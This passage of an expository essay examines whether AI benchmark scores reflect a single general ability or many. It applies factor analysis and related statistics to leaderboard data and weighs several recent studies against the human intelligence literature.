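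An experiment that improves one ability avoids this problem, because the researchers choose which children receive the help. The accounts predict different results:

| Account | Why scores correlate | Expected effect of improving one ability in a growing child |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | One cause affects every test | No spread to other abilities, unless the training also changes the common cause |
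| Thomson's sampling | Tests share elements | Immediate improvement on tests that use the improved elements |
| Mutualism | Abilities help one another grow | Gradual improvement in many other abilities |
| Process overlap | Tests share executive processes | Wide improvement if an executive process has changed, little otherwise |

Training studies in people can test these predictions, and studies of brain injuries and brain networks can show whether tasks share parts. Neither kind of study relies on natural differences between people, which create a further difficulty.

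### Differences between people and the workings of one person

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes a division, which Lee Cronbach pointed out in 1957, between psychologists who study how thinking works in general and those who study how people differ. The two groups can easily reach opposite conclusions about whether the mind has one ability or many, because they are answering different questions.

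Shalizi gives an example in which a strong g is no evidence of how any one person thinks. Suppose that verbal, spatial and problem-solving ability depend on separate parts of the brain and on separate genes, and that practice at one doesn't help with the others. Children who are well fed, healthy and well taught will still tend to do better at all three, so the quality of their upbringing will produce a general factor in their scores. The separate-mechanism and separate-learning versions of the claim would both be true of every child, even though the scores are positively correlated.

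Two abilities can even correlate positively across a group and negatively within one person. Students with more free time may do better in both algebra and essay writing, so marks in the two subjects correlate positively across students. But each student has limited time in the evening, so her essays may suffer in the weeks when she works hardest on algebra. Her own marks in the two subjects would then correlate negatively over the year.

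People could share a reasoning mechanism even if g is weak. If this mechanism worked equally well in everyone, people could rely mostly on it in every test, yet it would not contribute to the differences between their scores. Factor analysis would therefore not detect it, even though an injury that destroyed it would ruin a person's performance on all the tests.

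## How many separate abilities do AI benchmarks measure?

Factor analysis works on any table of scores, so researchers can apply it to AI models as well as to people. The table then has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

### Models as test-takers

Anyone can download an open AI model, adjust it slightly and publish it under a new name, and counting both versions is a bit like testing the same student twice. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and kept 591. They used a clustering program to drop near-duplicates, then removed models that were no longer on the site. Finally, they counted two models as too similar if both had the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and twenty keystrokes or fewer could turn one name into the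 other.

The twelve tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the model must choose the most likely of four continuations. Scores on the twelve tests were all positively correlated, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in people. The figure may be higher for models because all twelve tests were in text and several came from a single collection of exam questions. Ilić and Gignac also found a second factor, shared by the tests of knowledge and reading, and left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only accumulated learning.

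Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Cartography* that many entries on a public leaderboard are adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Counting these versions as separate models overstates the amount of evidence, and the largest model families have the most influence on the factors.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which is the ability to predict the next word of a text. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so a general factor could still lie behind all three. Burnell and colleagues also had barely more models than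 tasks, and a study of people would normally include far more participants than they had models.

### One number for many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how at least 15 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, a measure of how similarly they order the models, was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a benchmark's subject made only a small difference.

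Some of these correlations rest on very few models, because two benchmarks needed only five in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would still have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. Epoch also warns that benchmarks covering many years tend to agree more. One such benchmark includes both GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

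Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to describe each model by a single number. Their equation for a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores 73% when α is 1 and 88% when α is 2.

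The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On average, it accounted for 81% of the variance in benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% in those with more than 25. It might do worse on new scores, because the researchers calculated these percentages from the same scores they used to fit it.

Some of the equation's errors formed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. No single capability estimate can fix both errors, because raising Claude's estimate to match its programming scores makes the prediction for images even less accurate. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies train their models for different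 purposes. Greg Burnham's 2025 component analysis for Epoch likewise found two dimensions.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose one for simplicity. Their equation assumes one ability, so its fit is evidence that a single score is useful but can't establish that models have a single ability.

The same method produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model can score low even if it is very capable in its own field. Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with 155 overall and 160 in mathematics would do as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with 160 overall.

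Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor that accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The benchmarks in these studies rank models in much the same order. But each score is an average over hundreds or thousands of items, which affects how much the scores agree.

### What averaging hides

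Suppose two benchmarks have 200 items each, and any two of the 400 items correlate at only 0.05, whether they come from the same benchmark or not. A model's result on one item then accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the variance on another. In an average over many items, whatever is specific to each item largely cancels out, while the small part they share adds up. If n is the number of items in each benchmark and r is the correlation between items, the correlation between the two benchmark scores is:

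n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation between the two benchmark scores here is 10/10.95, or 0.91. The first principal component of the two scores would account for 96% of the variance, but the first component of the 400 items would account for only 5%. The same models answering the same questions would therefore appear to have almost one ability if we analyzed the benchmark scores, and a great many if we analyzed the items.

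Both figures are correct. Two models' scores on the first benchmark help a lot in predicting which will get more answers right on the second, but very little in predicting whether a model will answer one particular question correctly. The 95% of variance that items don't share could come from luck or from thousands of narrow abilities. Asking each model the same question many times would help to separate the two, because luck changes from one attempt to the next.

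Averaging items doesn't make all benchmarks agree. If items correlate at 0.05 within each of two benchmarks but at 0.02 across them, the benchmark scores correlate at 0.37. If items correlate at 0.04 across the benchmarks instead, the scores correlate at 0.73, about the same as Epoch's median. A strong correlation between benchmarks therefore shows that their items share something, even when any two items are almost uncorrelated.

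Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, show how much this matters in real data. They use a measure called effective dimensionality:

ED = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the share of the variance that one component accounts for. If one component accounts for everything, ED is 1, and if four components have equal shares, it is 4. For MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in 14 subjects, an analysis of the individual items gives an ED of 6.8, or about 4 after a correction for marking each answer only right or wrong. When the items are averaged by subject, ED falls to 1.1, which means in practice that the models that do best in biology also do best in economics.

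Averages can also make a secondary ability look larger. In a benchmark that tests whether models can call software functions, the second component accounted for 5% of the variance among items but 26% among category averages. This is probably because a small, unusual category counts as much as a large one once each is averaged.

### From two factors to eight

Sha and Zhao also analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six benchmarks and 4,576 models. Its ED was 1.7, and they describe the leaderboard as behaving like roughly two measurements. But a single factor could produce the same ED. The real correlations between benchmarks were not equal, but if every pair had correlated at 0.71, one factor would explain all the correlations and the ED would still be 1.7. The first component would account for 76% of the variance, almost exactly what Sha and Zhao found, and the other five would account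 for about 5% each. Sha and Zhao recommend ED for finding redundant benchmarks and warn against treating it as a count of factors.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, including general language understanding, answering questions in specialist fields, comprehension of long documents and graduate-level reasoning. They used the old rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1, and also required the factors to account for 85% of the variance.

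Neither rule is a reliable guide to the number of abilities. If the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks were pure chance, about 18 eigenvalues would still exceed 1. The second rule, which requires the factors to explain 85% of the variance, practically excludes a single factor. Even if one shared ability made every pair of benchmarks correlate at 0.73, the first component would account for only 74% of the variance, so the researchers would have to add more factors. Their method also treats the eight factors as uncorrelated by convention, so it cannot reveal a more general ability behind them. Maimon and colleagues describe eight as a balance between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, and do not claim that it is the one correct number.

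Their results are more informative about which benchmarks go together. GPQA and TriviaQA both ask factual questions, but GPQA's difficult science problems fall under graduate-level reasoning, while TriviaQA is grouped with comprehension of long documents. Mathematics problems share a factor with a test of faithful summaries, although someone grouping these benchmarks by subject would probably have put mathematics with science. The researchers suggest that mathematics and faithful summaries both require exactness, which is plausible, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

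Sha and Zhao found that a benchmark's labels can suggest too many or too few abilities. The function-calling benchmark has 20 categories but an ED of only 1.5. BigCodeBench is labeled only as practical coding but has an ED of 29. When they shuffled the data to see how many dimensions chance would produce, only eight or nine of BigCodeBench's dimensions exceeded chance, which is still more than its single label suggests.

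### The choice of tests and test-takers

Correlations between benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard varied widely. MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, correlated at 0.96. But IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, correlated at only 0.32 with MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. A researcher could therefore find one ability or two, depending on which pair they chose.

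The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are included. Across all 4,576 models, MuSR correlated at about 0.50 with MATH, a set of competition math problems. In a selected group of 188, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to differences in model size. They show that, in such a group, no weighted average of the two scores can correlate above 0.42 with both benchmarks.

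This also revives the complaint that a general score is arbitrary. When Sha and Zhao varied the weights of the six benchmarks at random, the top model changed 38% of the time. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, which is still in the top tenth. The general score was therefore a fair guide to which models were good at mathematics, but it did not identify the best one.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) also found weak agreement between scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with coloured grids, and results from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model that did better on the puzzles was often no more popular. They conclude that benchmarks of "intelligence" are a poor guide to practical usefulness, and that researchers should measure how widely and reliably a model performs without assuming a hidden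 ability behind it. Their position is close to the summary version of the claim.

The comparison supports their warning about puzzles but is limited evidence against a general factor. Votes depend on what people like, which may include an answer's tone and length. A general factor of the usual size can also exist even if a few pairs of tests hardly correlate. In the human data from Johnson and colleagues, some tests had much lower loadings on g than others.

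Adding people to the table can increase the number of factors. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and can do little better than guess on GPQA's science questions, while many models have the opposite pattern. No single scale of difficulty fits both groups. A Bayesian extension of Epoch's index therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. Its expected score has the form:

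score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Each θ is a test-taker's level on one ability, each a is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, d is its difficulty, and g is the score from guessing. The version with four abilities predicts left-out scores considerably better than the version with one.

But the data cover only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Without extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. The fourth ability also appears partly because nobody has given the oldest tests to the newest models. Four abilities are a workable description of these data, but more complete data might give a different number.

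### A general factor and one for each benchmark

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures, using individual items and more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each structure they calculated RMSEA, which measures how far its predicted correlations were from the real ones, and AUC, which measures how well it predicted answers they had held back. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

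| Structure | Factors | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated ability for each benchmark | 6 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 1 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through the benchmark abilities | 7 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 6 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 7 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
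| A general ability plus correlated benchmark abilities | 7 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The structure with unrelated abilities fits worst, because it implies no correlation between benchmarks. It still predicts the held-back answers as well as any other structure, probably because a model's other answers on the same benchmark are a good guide. Accurate prediction within benchmarks is therefore not evidence that they measure unrelated abilities. The last structure fits best but predicts much worse, which suggests that it has fitted chance patterns in the data.

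A structure with a general ability plus an unrelated one for each benchmark does well on both measures, and Hardy and colleagues use it in the rest of their analysis. But its seven factors need not be seven abilities. If a model often fails to put its answers in the form that one benchmark requires, it will lose marks throughout that benchmark and nowhere else, which would look like a missing ability even though the problem may only be formatting.

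Under each of the six structures, some pairs of items were still correlated after the researchers had accounted for all the factors, as two questions might be if they depended on the same obscure fact. A more detailed analysis could treat each group of such items as another small factor, so the number of factors has no natural upper limit below the number of items.

### Rating what each item demands

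All these methods infer abilities from differences between models, so their results can change whenever companies release new models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues start from the test items instead in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. Some of them also worked on the earlier study in which models could add 50-digit numbers but failed on much shorter ones.

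They wrote 18 scales in advance, each describing levels from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five concern fields of knowledge, and two concern how unusual and how long an item is. GPT-4o, a language model, then rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks on every scale. On a sample of items, its ratings largely agreed with those of five people. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it might require level 4 in reasoning about other minds but level 0 in reasoning about quantities.

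To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers:

- keep the items on which no other scale has a higher level
- calculate the share of these items that the model gets right at each level
- fit an S-shaped curve to those shares
- read off the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant items right. Repeating the hardest items many times would lower its average score below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Similarly, a high jumper who clears 1.80 metres half the time is no worse at jumping when the organisers keep setting the bar at 1.90. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models take the test, which is an advantage over factor analysis.

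The ratings also help predict whether a model will succeed on an item. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, trained a small program for each of 15 models to make this prediction from the item's levels. The team reports AUCs of 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks the programs had not seen. A model's average score would be little help here, because it gives the same prediction for the easiest and hardest items in a benchmark.

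The researchers chose the 18 scales, so they did not discover that there are 18 abilities. The ADeLe Team says the initial list matters little, as long as researchers check how well it predicts and select the scales that matter for each model. Two different lists could therefore both work well.

The scales also distinguish between kinds of task demand, which may not correspond to separate abilities in models. Zhou and colleagues found mostly low or moderate correlations between the levels of different scales, so items that demand a lot of one thing often demand little of another. Sprinting and shot-put make very different demands, but if some athletes train hard for both and others for neither, the same people will do well in both. Similarly, models could show a strong general factor even though tasks make eighteen distinct demands. However, Zhou and colleagues report that a model's knowledge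 depends mostly on its size, while reasoning improves in models that work through a problem at length before answering. This suggests that models can differ in at least two ways.

The same ratings support a stricter version of Mitchell's warning about benchmark names. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with the abilities their items measure well. The two lists matched best for SciBench, where they shared two of the five abilities that appeared on either list. For nine of the benchmarks, the lists had nothing in common. These results depend on how strict the standard is for saying that a benchmark measures an ability, but they are another reason not to count abilities by counting benchmarks.

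### Can a jagged model have one general factor?

The ADeLe Team objects to the whole practice of finding a few factors in AI scores. They say it is inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their capabilities are jagged.

A single factor can explain models' scores even when their abilities are jagged. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on a law exam and 10, 20 and 30 on a puzzle that nearly every child can solve. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the variance. Yet each model is much better at law than at the puzzle, which would be very surprising in a person. Factor analysis does not detect this gap because correlations do not depend on the average score on each test. In the equation from Ho and colleagues, the puzzle would have a high difficulty even though nearly every child can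 solve it.

The ADeLe Team explains why in its criticism of factor analysis. If nearly all models of a generation have a capability, or nearly all lack it, that capability does not account for differences between them, and no factor appears for it. The team is therefore right to object when someone treats the number of factors as a count of what models can do, but the statistical finding and the jaggedness can both be real.

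Models can also have different strengths and weaknesses even when there is a general factor. If the factor accounts for 75% of the variance on a typical benchmark, the remaining 25% has a standard deviation half as large as that of the scores themselves. A model with an average general score could easily rank well above the middle on one benchmark and well below it on another. The factor leaves far more of the variance unexplained on single items, as in the example where items correlated at 0.05. If companies' models have consistently different strengths, as the programming and image benchmarks suggest, we need more than one factor to describe them.

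Haznitrama and colleagues found both a strong general factor and failures on tasks that are easy for people. In one test, the player has to find a token hidden in one of several boxes, without reopening boxes already known to be empty. When the models could see their previous moves only in pictures, several scored close to zero on the harder version, while people with the same help scored about 98%. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the pictures, although the text contained no new information about the boxes. Newer models may do better with pictures. The failures had little to do with how many factors the benchmarks share.

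## Why do AI benchmark scores rise together?

A language model that is better than its predecessor at mathematics is usually also better at coding, law and reading charts. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham describes two worlds in which this would happen. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers must improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

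The contingent world is the separate-learning version of the claim, applied to AI. Burnham finds precedents for both worlds. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

Which world we live in matters for forecasting. In the contingent world, Burnham writes, someone has to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, so AI will keep improving across the board only while companies have the money to work on everything. In the deep world, a company's work on coding also improves its models somewhat at mathematics, at no extra cost.

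A company that trains a larger network may improve a hundred abilities with one decision, without working on each separately. They still need not be a single ability, just as good food and schooling can improve many different abilities in Shalizi's imaginary children.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still treats the cause of the correlations as an open question that may have no definitive answer. If there is an underlying factor like IQ, it may be related to how much text a system can reason over coherently. Epoch also mentions METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. The logarithm of the time horizon correlated closely with Epoch's index until newer models became too capable for the test to measure. But anything that rises with each generation of models will correlate with the index,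 whether general intelligence is one ability or many.

### The Claude component

Burnham analyzed a table of scores on benchmarks created since 2023, including only models with at least eight scores each. He filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models. The first principal component accounted for about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise.

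The second component had positive weights for benchmarks in which a model operates a computer, does office work or plays a factory-building game, and negative weights for tests of video and image understanding and for very hard mathematics. Burnham first interpreted this as skill at long practical tasks combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. A colleague described the component more briefly as "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

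The second component had to contrast some benchmarks with others, because the first component's weights were all positive and any component uncorrelated with it must have weights of both signs. But the method did not require that contrast to separate one company's models from the rest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding tasks in which a model works through many steps by itself. If a single underlying ability determined all the scores, that focus should have made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics too, but it did not.

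Burnham calls this "not very strong evidence" for the contingent world. The component is small, and a large shared ability plus a few skills that need separate work would also produce it. His method of filling in missing scores may have exaggerated the component, because the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models. He thinks companies' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though data bought for one industry might also help with others.

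The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering than their general scores suggest. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both score within a point of their general level. Anthropic may have worked harder on mathematics, or its other work may have started to help, but we can't tell which from the scores.

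### Models released years apart

In its simplest form, the contingent world needs only a calendar to produce correlated scores. Suppose developers improve mathematics and coding by entirely separate work, but at the same steady pace. A model's score on either benchmark is then:

score = progress + noise

Progress depends only on the release date. Noise is whatever is peculiar to that model on that benchmark; it has a variance of 1 and is independent from one benchmark to the next. The two benchmarks have only progress in common, so their covariance is the variance of progress, V. Each has a total variance of V + 1, which makes the correlation:

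r = V / (V + 1)

Let V be 4 for models released over four years, which makes the correlation 4/5, or 0.8. The variance of steady progress grows with the square of the time it covers, so for models released within a single year V is a sixteenth as large, 0.25, and the correlation is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. With ten such benchmarks, the first component would account for 82% of the variance in the four-year table and 28% in the one-year table. An analyst who saw only the four-year table would report a strong general factor, although no ability in this example affects another.

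Epoch AI's warning about benchmarks that cover many years applies to time horizons and FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Both correlate highly with other benchmarks, even though current models differ on them.

Models released close together give a better test of general ability. Suppose that models released at the same time also differ in a real general ability with a variance of 1. The correlation between benchmark scores would rise only from 0.80 to 0.83 for models released over four years, but from 0.20 to 0.56 for models released within one year.

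A high correlation between benchmark scores among models released around the same time would still not prove that one general ability underlies them. In any month, some developers have far more money than others, and many sell a large model alongside a small, cheap one. A rich developer can work on each skill separately and beat a poor one on every benchmark.

### Adjusting for size

Larger networks tend to do better at most things, so size may explain why benchmark scores rise together. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns tested this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 19 kinds of problem from BBH. The average rank correlation between scores on two kinds of problem was 0.64. The correlation was 0.93 between looking up facts about penguins in a table and answering questions about coloured objects, but only 0.11 between judging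 statements about sport and working out who is lying.

For each kind of problem, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters. The curves accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores. He then correlated the residuals, the amounts by which models did better or worse than their size predicted. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

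Kearns concludes that the general factor in AI scores is best explained as a proxy for scale. His figures support a weaker conclusion, because three-quarters of the average correlation remained after he adjusted for the number of parameters. Some of the remainder could still be due to scale, since the number of parameters does not measure how much text a model learned from.

He also reports that the dominant factor splits into smaller ones in his preferred statistical model, which includes size. In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the problems share. In his model, the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the same S-shaped relationship but no information about size gave almost identical figures of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split seems to come from the S-shaped relationship and have little to do with size.

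Even if size explained the whole general factor, the factor would still be real. If training a larger network improved counting, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects, the developer would not have had to work on each separately. Someone who showed that brain size fully explained g in people would claim to have found the cause of g. Kearns makes no causal claim, because his study is observational.

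His results also suggest that performance on different tasks improves at different model sizes. Counting objects and understanding dates improve in fairly small models, sarcasm and causal judgement in larger ones, and tracking shuffled objects mostly in the largest.

### Adjusting for release date

Developers seldom publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. The scores came from a July 2026 leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and covered 96 configurations of 89 models on twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as carrying out a bank's procedures, and the other eight cover science, coding, long documents and following instructions. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively,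 with an average correlation of 0.79.

Zhu extracted three factors, and the first explained 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on this factor. When Zhu subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark's scores and extracted the factors again, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

This estimate is very uncertain. The fall was 14.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points before the analysis and reports missing it. With only one row for each model, the fall was 24.1 points. Among 58 models with known training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them), adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. The measure is therefore probably unstable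 in small samples.

The shares also depend on extracting three factors, whereas parallel analysis retained only one, both before and after adjusting for release date. By that test, models released at the same time still differ mainly along one dimension.

In his other test, Zhu looked for smaller abilities by hiding one work benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, first using their average and then using three factors. With a linear method, the average explained 77% of the variance in the scores of models left out of the fitting, and the three factors explained 81%. The interval for the improvement excludes zero, and the factors also did better on seven of the eight other benchmarks. Methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups instead of fitting straight lines, gave the opposite result, but they predicted the work benchmarks less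 accurately.

So a single average probably loses some information, though not much. Some of the improvement may come from near-duplicates, because a factor, unlike a plain average, can give extra weight to a hidden benchmark's close relative. Two of the twelve benchmarks are versions of the same test of command-line work, and two more belong to one family of tests for conversational agents. Zhu notes that hiding all four work benchmarks at once would be a stricter test.

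### What disappears with the date

Subtracting the trend over time can also remove real general progress. In the four-year example, "progress" stood for separate work on mathematics and coding, but it could equally stand for one ability that developers improve steadily. The formula would be the same, as would the correlations of 0.8 over four years and 0.2 within one. In that case, an analyst who subtracted the trend completely would find no correlation and might wrongly conclude that there had never been a general ability.

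Zhu makes the same point about adjusting for date. Newer models have newer data, better algorithms and more training after the first stage, so the part of their scores that changes with date includes real improvement.

The same problem arises with children. Both vocabulary and arithmetic improve a great deal between the ages of five and fifteen. Comparing only ten-year-olds removes that growth, whether it came from one maturing ability or from separate lessons, but still shows whether those who are ahead in one subject are ahead in the other. IQ tests compare people with others of their own age, so human g mostly describes differences within an age group. A general factor calculated from GPT-2 and its distant successors also reflects growth, so its size is not directly comparable with that of human g.

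### Has the general factor weakened?

David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also subtracts the trend over time. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. On the simplest version of the contingent view, benchmarks have only release date in common, so the correlation would have fallen to about zero. The remaining correlation fits the contingent view only if some developers are ahead of their contemporaries in many subjects at once. That is plausible, given how much their budgets differ, but it is a further assumption.

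Krakauer also divides the models by period and analyses each group separately, using four benchmarks that cover exam questions, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He thinks the general factor was strongest when every company was training larger networks in much the same way, and that it weakened as companies specialised, for example by building models that reason at length before they answer.

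The last group is far too small to support this. With only four models, the first component of four unrelated benchmarks would explain a little over 60% of the variance on average, so the 64% in the table is about what chance would produce. Krakauer accepts that parallel analysis is impossible with four models and calls the result descriptive.

The evidence for a drop between the two middle periods is only slightly stronger. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer argues that the passage of time cannot explain this, because models within a period are only a few months apart. But the first of these periods lasted about a year and the second about six months, and scores on the competition mathematics benchmark were rising by about 34 percentage points a year. The longer period therefore contains more shared progress, which would raise its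 correlations even if nothing else had changed. With only seven models in each period, one unusual model could also make a large difference.

Krakauer's evidence that models trade one skill for another is also weaker than it looks. After subtracting the first component from all 19 models' scores, he finds that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must then be below it on at least one other. With five benchmarks, the leftover correlations will average about −0.25 if the benchmarks' leftover variances are similar.

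The exceptions were competition mathematics and graduate-level science, which still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding, which correlated at 0.53. These pairs may well share something beyond the general factor.

The paper also gives inconsistent counts. The text reports that all 28 correlations among six benchmarks are positive, but six benchmarks have only 15 pairs, the number given in the chart's caption. Eight benchmarks, a number the text mentions elsewhere, would have 28 pairs. All the correlations are positive on either count, so the mistake does not affect the finding of a positive manifold.

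### Pointing at objects and reading documents

In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) compared 51 models on twelve benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world, such as the software that guides a robot. The tasks include pointing to free space in a picture and working out a scene from several photographs. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.487.

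To find out what these benchmarks share, Navasardyan and Davtyan built a general score from nine others with no special connection to space or robots, including tests of document reading and graduate-level science. The first component of the twelve physical benchmarks correlated with this general score at 0.95. After the researchers controlled for the general score, the average absolute correlation between the physical benchmarks fell to 0.250. With 51 models, unrelated scores would average about 0.11 by this measure. The number of pairs that correlated above 0.5 fell from 34 of 66 to 6.

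The correlation between a benchmark of robot planning and one of depth and counting fell from 0.73 to 0.24. The correlation between two tests of pointing barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.80, so they presumably measure some of the same specific skill.

The fall from 0.487 to 0.250 has a different meaning from the similar falls that Kearns and Zhu report. Kearns removed the effect of size and Zhu removed the trend over time, whereas Navasardyan and Davtyan removed the general factor itself. Their result is evidence that the same general factor covers both reading documents and understanding physical space, but it does not show what causes that factor. Size and date could both be causes, since the models appeared between 2024 and 2026 and those with published sizes had between 1 billion and 241 billion parameters.

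### Training data

Krakauer suggests that language models' scores could correlate without any shared mechanism because the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. The text would also have to differ between models, since identical text could not explain why some models do better than others. A developer who collects twice as much of the web, for example, gets more mathematics, law and code at once, which could raise scores in all three. A single textbook may also help with several benchmarks, much as one of Thomson's elements serves several tests.

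A small comparison in *Information Capacity* (2025) suggests that the mix of training data matters as well as the amount. The paper measures how well models compress text, which depends on how well they predict it. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B scored 52, 61 and 83 on Chinese exam questions, and they ranked in the same order at compressing Chinese text. Gemma is the largest of the three, yet it scored 26 on a coding benchmark where Qwen scored 58. If the differences come from what each model was trained on, then a developer has to supply Chinese and code separately, as in the contingent world. But three models will rank in the same order on two unrelated tests one time in six, and compression is only indirect evidence of what was in the training data.

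Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, and can prepare for them. A company that collects practice problems for a popular coding benchmark will probably do the same for a popular science benchmark. The two scores will then rise together, even if practice for one benchmark doesn't help with the other.

### Ceilings and the choice of benchmarks

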